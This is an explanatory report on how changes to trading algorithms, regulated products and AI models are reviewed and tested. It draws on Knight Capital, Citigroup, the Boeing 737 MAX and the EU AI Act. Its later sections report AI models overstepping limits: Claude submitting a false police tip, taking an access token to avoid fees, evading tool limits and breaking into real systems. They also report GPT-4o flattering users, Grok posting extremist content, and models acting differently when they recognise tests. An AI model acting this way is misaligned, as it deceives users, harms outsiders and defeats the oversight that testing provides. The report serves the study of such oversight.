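When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there as well.

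Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

Knight had controls, but they didn't prevent the unwanted trades. Some checked orders before they reached the faulty router, so they couldn't catch an error inside it. Another limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen that didn't display the limit.

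A limit on the size of each order probably wouldn't have helped either, because Knight traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares per trade, which is an ordinary size. A throttle or a limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders much sooner. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event.

The American rule had been in force for a year. Knight's staff had assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certification in March 2012, believing it confirmed compliance. A firm that assesses itself may check that its existing controls work without looking for missing ones.

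Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Losses of that size give firms a strong reason to prevent such errors but do little to discourage profitable trading that harms others.

### The mistaken basket of May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the incident.

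The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, then clicked "OK" on a final pop-up that gave the remaining value as about $196 billion.

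Hard blocks had meanwhile stopped some of the basket, and other controls caught more of it later:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

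Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the remaining orders, about 14 minutes after placing them. The algorithm worked as intended, but the instruction it carried out was mistaken. The total would probably have been far higher if the algorithm hadn't been designed to spread its sales over the day.

Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. Stockholm's main index also fell sharply, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The event became known as the Nordic flash crash. A flash crash is a sudden fall in prices that soon reverses.

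The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had only a soft block. The hard blocks on individual orders allowed up to $2 billion per stock, more than 30 times the value of the intended basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

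Eleven days after the crash, Citigroup introduced a $4 billion hard block in London, which would have stopped the entire $444 billion basket. A mistaken basket of $3 billion, about 50 times the intended size, could still pass that check. Citigroup also cut its limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, which gives better protection against smaller mistakes.

Human monitoring also failed. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called colleagues and read news services to find out why the market was falling, unaware that their own firm was selling. A second team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team only sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

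The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, added £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticizes Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It also notes that the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. A regulator that doesn't approve algorithms can still examine a firm's controls, but Citigroup had not installed a basic block after four years of warnings.

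BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, announced a further fine of €12,975,000 in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Citigroup's German subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its computer trading to London, but BaFin still held the subsidiary responsible, according to Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error*.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

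The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often with small pilot trades. Self-assessments had improved since a 2018 review.

Testing was less consistent. Some firms used simple simulations or didn't try a wide range of market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the supplier had developed the software. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal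 assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms.

These results are fairly encouraging evidence that firms have the required controls. They are weaker evidence that the controls would work in a crisis, because the FCA relied on self-assessments, other data from the firms and meetings with their staff. Citigroup also had many controls in 2022, but they did not prevent its trading error that year.

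### Harm within the limits

Pre-trade controls are good at stopping blunders, which usually involve an extreme price, order size or number of messages. They may miss a harmful strategy that keeps these within normal ranges. In "spoofing", for example, a trader places orders to buy shares without intending to complete them. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their prices, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the original orders. Each order can have a normal price and size, and the number of messages can stay well below the limit.

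RTS 6 deals with manipulation separately, in Article 13, which requires firms to run automated surveillance of all their trading and produce alerts by the following trading day. This surveillance can reveal patterns across many orders, but only after the harm is done. The FCA found that some firms considered misconduct more thoroughly in surveillance than during testing, when they could still have changed the algorithm.

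Surveillance also depends on knowing what to look for. A firm can program its system to detect spoofing because regulators and traders already know how spoofing works. An algorithm that learns by trial and error might find a profitable but harmful strategy that its developers did not intend and nobody has described.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Economists have studied one such strategy, in which competing algorithms learn to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated companies that let algorithms set their prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much profit each choice will bring over time. The algorithms couldn't communicate with each other, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

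After many rounds, the algorithms consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival responded with its own cuts, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels discipline their members.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders had private information about an asset's value. Competing traders would normally trade aggressively on such information, which moves the price toward that value. The learning algorithms traded less aggressively, and they made larger profits while prices became less informative.

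This happened in two ways. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish a rival that traded too heavily, as in the earlier study. In markets with more random trading, they abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results. Because they all had the same learning bias, they all became cautious without needing punishment.

Other researchers doubt that such results are a serious threat. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the Q-learning algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One reason is that these algorithms can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices, and a shop that changes its prices daily would never get that far. The objection is weaker for financial markets, where a program can trade thousands of times a day, although conditions may change before it has finished learning.

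In *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argue that high prices can result from algorithms trying too few alternatives. When they made Q-learning algorithms explore more, the algorithms competed harder, and some more sophisticated programs exploited the seemingly collusive ones. Better algorithms might therefore reduce the problem, but only if firms use them, and a firm making unusually high profits has little reason to replace its software.

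*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from German gas stations, a real market though not a financial one. Profit margins rose at stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms, but only where they had competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted them. This is consistent with algorithms learning not to compete, but the researchers had to infer from pricing changes which stations used algorithms.

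If trading algorithms did learn to hold back in this way, pre-trade controls probably wouldn't detect it, since every order could be smaller and more cautious than a competitive one. A firm's own tests might miss it too, because firms often test an algorithm on records of past trading, where no live competitor can punish or reward it by reacting to its orders.

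## Which changes are large enough to need a new review?

Regulators differ on which changes are routine and which need a new review. Most of their tests are based on how a change might affect a product's safety or behavior. The EU's test for general-purpose AI models instead measures how much computing the change took, so it misses some of the easiest ways to change what a chatbot does.

### Four legal tests

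| Test | Which changes count | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for 510(k) devices | A change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in its intended use | A new submission to the FDA |
| ESMA briefing on trading algorithms | Any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm | New tests and approval within the firm |
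| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose | A new conformity assessment |
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | A modification by another company that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the modification |

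The FDA's test depends on the word "significantly", and the device's maker is the first to apply the test. Under the agency's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change that only restores a device to its cleared specification, or only strengthens its cybersecurity, normally doesn't need a submission. A change that creates a new risk of serious harm, alters a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance probably does.

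ESMA sets a much lower threshold, since a modification counts if it "may" alter behavior at all. Its examples include new pricing rules, a different way of splitting orders, use in another market, changed risk limits, a replacement data feed, and retraining. A low threshold is workable here because the firm does the testing and doesn't have to wait for a regulator.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification". A change can qualify without making the system worse, because the test is whether it affects compliance. But the provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance, much as with an FDA change plan. Article 43(4) applies this exception to systems that keep learning in use, as long as the provider set out the changes in the first assessment and documented them.

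Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later updates.

Schnurr illustrates the unclear cases with a program that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the program on the past year's applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist, would count. Lowering the score involves no new code or data, but it could change who gets an interview. A retailer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and has to arrange the new assessment.

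When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets companies keep test results for anything the modification doesn't affect.

Companies also have more time to comply, because a law published in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

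Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model in principle becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, as a practical indicator. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit for the modification is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

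The European Commission chose compute partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The compute test never applies to the original developer. The Commission considers everything the developer does to a model after the main training run to be part of the same model's lifecycle, so none of the developer's updates legally creates a new model. The developer still has continuing duties, such as keeping its documentation up to date.

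### Small changes that add up

ESMA's warning about small changes concerns recalibrations in particular. Suppose a firm recalibrates an algorithm every month, and each recalibration makes its average order 6% larger. No single step looks important, but after a year the average order is about twice as large (1.06¹² ≈ 2.01).

A fixed point of comparison helps catch small changes that add up, as it does with bio-creep. In its 2017 guidance, the FDA tells makers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version. The AI Act uses the original assessment as its reference point. The compute test, however, does not add up the changes when several companies modify a model in turn. If five companies each used a tenth of the original compute, none would become a provider, although together they would have used half.

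Effects can also build up across products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses the estimate to advise on anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the makers of the other two systems validated them with the old estimates, so the ward alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed them.

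### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change can also look minor to people who rely on an assessment of an earlier design. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In Boeing's early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and roughly quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees.

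The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers responsible for approving the aircraft's safety said they did not. In 2019, the FAA said the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

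Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The NTSB found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption had not included a faulty sensor, which would set off several other cockpit warnings at the same time.

MCAS relied on a single sensor. False readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

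A fourfold increase in a function's power over the flight controls would probably count as significant under the FDA's test, and certainly as material under ESMA's. But a well-worded test helps only if the people applying it have current information. In this case, some officials knew what had changed, but others judging the aircraft's safety had an outdated description. A rule on changes should therefore specify who must receive the new details and require a review of the assumptions behind the old assessment. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that act on the flight controls without a command from the crew.

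Outdated information can also cause the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct change. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a program that screens people and companies for a lender and has to adapt when the legal rule changes. When the approval check still used cases labeled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including 470 proposals of the exactly correct one. The check worked only after the researcher relabeled the old cases under the new rule.

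### Four changes to one chatbot

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model and builds a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Regulators have assessed it as a medical device. The company then makes four changes:

- **New weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The company trains the model further on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of medical conversations.
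- **A new system prompt.** The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The old one told it to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist, and the new one tells it to answer them.
- **A new tool.** The chatbot can now order repeat prescriptions from a pharmacy.
- **A looser filter.** A separate program used to block any answer that it rated as more than 10% likely to cause harm. The company raises this limit to 40%.

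ESMA's briefing covers only trading, so the table borrows its wording for comparison:

| Change | FDA | ESMA's wording | AI Act | Compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, if clinical performance could change significantly | Yes | Yes, if it affects compliance, for example on accuracy | No |
| New system prompt | Very likely, because the chatbot now advises on doses | Yes | Very likely, and the intended purpose may have changed | No |
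| New tool | Very likely, because the chatbot now acts as well as answers | Yes | Very likely | No |
| Looser filter | Very likely, because it weakens a safeguard | Yes | Likely | No |

The entries for the FDA and the AI Act assume that the company had not planned the changes in advance. With a suitable plan, the company might be able to change the weights without a new review. The FDA would be much less likely to accept the new tool in a plan, since planned changes must keep a device within its intended use.

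Only training the new weights uses training compute. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company's 100 million tokens took about 1/150,000 of the original compute. To cross the one-third limit, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as it used.

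The other three changes use no training compute, but they turn a chatbot that referred patients to a pharmacist into one that recommends a dose and orders the medicine, with weaker checks on its answers. They probably change the chatbot's behavior more than the extra training did.

Akhtyamov's simulation gives some evidence of how much a screening program's behavior can change when it can alter its instructions and rules but not a model's weights. When the program accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, it adopted 309 harmful changes. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. It had reduced false alarms by flagging fewer cases, and reviewers saw few of its misses because they checked only 5% of the cases it cleared. With a stricter check against past cases, it adopted 144 changes, none of which increased errors on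 a separate set of past cases. The simulation used simple rules in place of a language model, so the numbers may not apply to chatbots.

The Commission designed the compute test to identify who has a model provider's duties, not to judge whether a chatbot is safe. A small business that rewrites a prompt shouldn't have to document a model that another company built. The medicines chatbot would have to meet the Act's high-risk rules regardless of the compute test's result.

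The gap is larger for a general assistant that isn't classed as high-risk. Schnurr notes that such systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so they have no approved version to compare a change with. If the company made the same four kinds of change to a general assistant, the Act would not require a new assessment unless the changes gave it a high-risk purpose. Even this exception is hard to apply to an assistant that can plan and use tools, because it might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone having chosen to deploy it for that.

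ESMA's wording would cover all four changes, but it could also cover a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt, because even a trivial edit may alter what a language model writes. A company could run a quick automatic test after each edit, but a regulator couldn't review every edit.

### What users can know of a change

A change that needs no new review can still matter to the product's users. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", which occurs when even an expert user can't work out why a new version gives a different result from the old one for the same input. Sometimes nobody has kept a usable record of what changed. In other cases, the record exists but the user can't get it in time, or it is too technical to help.

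They give the example of a program that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist center. After eight months, the hospitals update their CT scanner software, which alters the images. The maker retrains the program on newer cases, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. The update stays within the limits of the original assessment, so the AI Act does not require a new assessment. But the program now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often.

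Suppose a doctor who doesn't know this follows the program's advice to keep a patient under observation, and the patient gets worse. The maker can show that the program met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the program, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor about the update.

Telling users about every update wouldn't solve this, because busy doctors would soon ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose a second, lower threshold that triggers a notice to users but not a new assessment. The maker measures several aspects of the system's performance when it goes into use and again after each update. If the combined difference from the starting values exceeds a set limit, the maker informs users.

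Suppose the limit is 8 points. An update raises overall accuracy by 1 point, the transfer rate for elderly patients by 6, and the share of borderline cases with changed advice by 4. The total is 11, so doctors see a short notice on the screen where they make the decision, with a link to the details. Auditors receive a fuller record. Because changes are measured from fixed starting values, a series of small changes can also add up to more than the limit.

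The result depends heavily on what the maker measures. If the maker had tracked only overall accuracy, the same update would have scored 1 point and doctors would not have been told about it. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can settle which measures and limits to use, and want makers to document the reasons for their choices.

Measuring only from a fixed starting point can also miss changes between one version and the next. If an update returned the program to its original behavior, the total change would fall to zero and the rule would trigger no notice, even though doctors had spent months getting used to the newer version. A maker could avoid this by also comparing each update with the version it replaces.

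## How does a general-purpose model's behavior change, and can tests track it?

A general-purpose model's behavior can change when its developer trains it further, or when someone changes its instructions, filters, tools or the material it reads. Tests before release catch some of the resulting problems but have missed serious ones. This is partly because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and partly because recent models can often distinguish tests from real use.

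### What can change after release

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on its input, which usually contains much more than the user's question. The input to a chatbot may begin with a system prompt, followed by notes from earlier conversations, pages from a web search and the conversation so far. The model uses all of this to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Changing any part of the input can therefore change the answer.

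| What changes | Example | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer rewards the model for answers that users like | Yes |
| System prompt | A company tells its chatbot to be blunter | No |
| Filters | A separate program blocks fewer answers about chemistry | No |
| Tools | The model can now send emails as well as draft them | No |
| Memory | The chatbot saves a note that a user dislikes being contradicted, and the note goes into every later conversation | No |
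| Retrieved data | A web page that the model reads contains false information or hidden instructions | No |
| People and other agents | A seller's AI agent tells a buyer's agent that the buyer's manager has approved a higher price | No |

A general-purpose model's behavior can change because a company decides to retrain it or loosen a filter. Memory, retrieved data and other agents can also change what a model does without any such decision, much as worn road markings can change how a car drives. Ferrario and Hatherley add less visible causes, including changes to data pipelines and to other software a system depends on.

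The AI developer Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations have to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. A test of one product may therefore be a poor guide to how the other handles a request to break into a computer.

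### GPT-4o: an update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fueled people's anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

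The fault came from further training. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, software scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

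OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, even though its model specification discourages it. The company launched the model despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

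The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in wide use for about four days.

The OpenAI tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company also measured some faults in the model's own behavior, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. It has since promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch, test for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates.

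### Grok: old instructions in new input

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code that prepares Grok's input, which had accidentally added a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. Grok therefore replied to threads full of extremist posts with extremist posts of its own.

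The instructions were active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot on X. The company said other services using its Grok models were unaffected, which supports its view that the weights did not cause the behavior. But the explanation may be incomplete, because Engadget notes that the bot made some of the Nazi references without prompting from users.

xAI was also changing Grok's instructions deliberately at around the same time. One new instruction told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times put a set of political questions to Grok under different versions of the prompt. By July 11, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reported. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompt had a large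 effect but did not override everything the model had learned in training. With deliberate and accidental changes so close together, outsiders can't easily tell which of them caused a particular post.

### Claude: actions that nobody requested

GPT-4o and Grok did harm through what they wrote, but models can also take unintended actions. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had done so on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests or internal work without being asked. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

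In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

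Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

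Claude submitted the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam marking had kept the tip from wasting detectives' time long before Anthropic's monitoring found it.

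Anthropic describes most of the actions in its report as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a bug, so a developer probably can't just train it away.

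Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. Because Anthropic already knew about these cases, this is only modest evidence that the tools will stop the next case.

### Chance and the range of inputs

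Tests before release give some warning. In its June 2026 system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Taking the access token fits that description fairly well. But no one can predict from a general warning which website the model will misuse, or how often.

A model can behave differently even when the same test is repeated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were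 off.

If the true rate is 9 in 43, or about 21%, a tester who ran the exercise once would have a 79% chance of not seeing the failure. After five runs, the chance would still be 31% (0.79⁵). A much rarer failure takes far more runs to find. The results vary because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, and one different choice early on can change what an agent does next.

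The inputs vary even more. Suppose a chatbot has 10 tools that its customers can turn on or off, 20 system prompts, and 100 types of question. That makes 2¹⁰ × 20 × 100, or about 2 million combinations, before anyone varies the wording. Running each one ten times would take about 20 million tests. Many combinations will produce similar behavior, so testers can reasonably try a sample. But a sample can easily miss a failure like Grok's, which came largely from the combination of particular instructions and particular posts.

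### Models that recognize a test

A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". It is now common in the most capable models, though its effect on their behavior is less clear.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, each company's newest scored highest. The scores may partly reflect writing style, because the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other models. A model that can tell tests from real use when asked may not consider the question unprompted, or act on the answer.

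Some models say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2025 that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, than for earlier models. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity, whether or not they said so.

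Anthropic now looks for signs of this internal activity in its automated audits. It counts a case if the model appears to treat the situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the shares from the system card for Mythos 5.2:

| Model | Share of audit records in which test recognition affected a choice |
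|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These shares do not mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves 43% of the time when nobody is testing it. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The direction matters because the results are too favorable if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, and too harsh if it takes more risks because it treats the situation as unreal.

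Experiments show that recognizing a test can affect how a model behaves. In several studies that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite, models behaved differently in safety tests when researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured.

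Evaluators have already lost some evidence because models recognized their tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. The model had often recognized these scenarios as tests, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator also declined to assess another advanced model because it too often said it suspected it was being tested. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that test recognition is more common than it believes.

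A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security exercises in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured and Claude was connected to the open internet. Mistaking the situation for a test doesn't fully explain Claude's behavior. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked.

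### Volkswagen and the road test

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently during testing. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. Laboratories test cars on rollers, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. The software used signs like this to run the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by measuring them on the road with portable equipment.

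The European Union was already preparing a road test, because diesel cars from many makers polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass both the laboratory test and the road test. In the road test, a car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions as it drives through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. The EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114.

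The road test worked fairly well. Roadside measurements in European cities have since found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under it than from earlier ones. A maker could no longer pass by cleaning up the exhaust only in the laboratory. However, the test did nothing about cars already on the road, and it covers only a set range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a maker could still design a car to do well within that range.

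For AI models, the closest equivalent is to measure behavior in real use, or in tests that closely resemble it. A developer could give a new model the opening of a real conversation, with the user's permission, and see how it continues. This would work for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. It works less well for agents, because a recorded website can't respond to an action that nobody took. Firms that test trading algorithms on past prices have the same problem.

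Testing agents on live websites would solve that problem but can harm other people. A car's road test adds only a little exhaust to the air, while Anthropic's test put a false statement into a police department's records. Moving tests offline protects outsiders but may make the tests easier for a model to recognize.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the code. Training can lead a model to act differently in tests without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. Regulators could also measure a car's emissions in milligrams per kilometer and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no such unit for how much a model flatters users or gets around restrictions.

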